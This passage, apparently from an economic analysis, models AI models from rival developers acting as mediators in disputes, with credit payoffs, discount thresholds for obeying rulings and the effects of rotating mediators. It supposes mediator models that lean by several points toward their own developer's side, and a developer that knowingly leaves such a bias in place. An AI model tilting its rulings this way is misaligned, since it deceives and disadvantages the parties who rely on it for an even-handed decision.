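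An open-weight model is the hardest to take away, because both sides can keep a copy. A panel of models can also survive the withdrawal of one member if a spare is ready. The panel's long detection time is less of a concern because a 5-point leaning in one of three models moves the result by only about 2.5 points.

Rotation gives each side a surprisingly strong incentive to obey. Suppose two developers' models strictly alternate, and each has a tilt of 5 towards its own side. A side then gains 15 credits from mediation when its own developer's model decides and 5 when the other's does. By the same reasoning as before, it obeys a ruling that costs it 30 credits if *d* is at least 0.76 when the other's model decides next, or 0.74 when its own does. Both thresholds are close to the 0.75 needed with an even-handed mediator and well below the 0.86 needed if the rival's model decided every case.

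But if the tilts exceed 10, a side does worse during the other developer's turns than it would without a mediator. It then has a reason to use the mediator only when its own developer's model is deciding. The other side would see this immediately and could do the same, which would end the arrangement.

A side that notices a bias may still be unable to stop it. If the tilt against it is 5, it still gains 5 credits per dispute by staying, so its threat to give up mediation isn't very convincing. The developer that supplies the mediator may realise this and leave the bias in place. A threat to leave is much stronger if the side can switch to an even-handed mediator for a small fee, because it would then gain by leaving.
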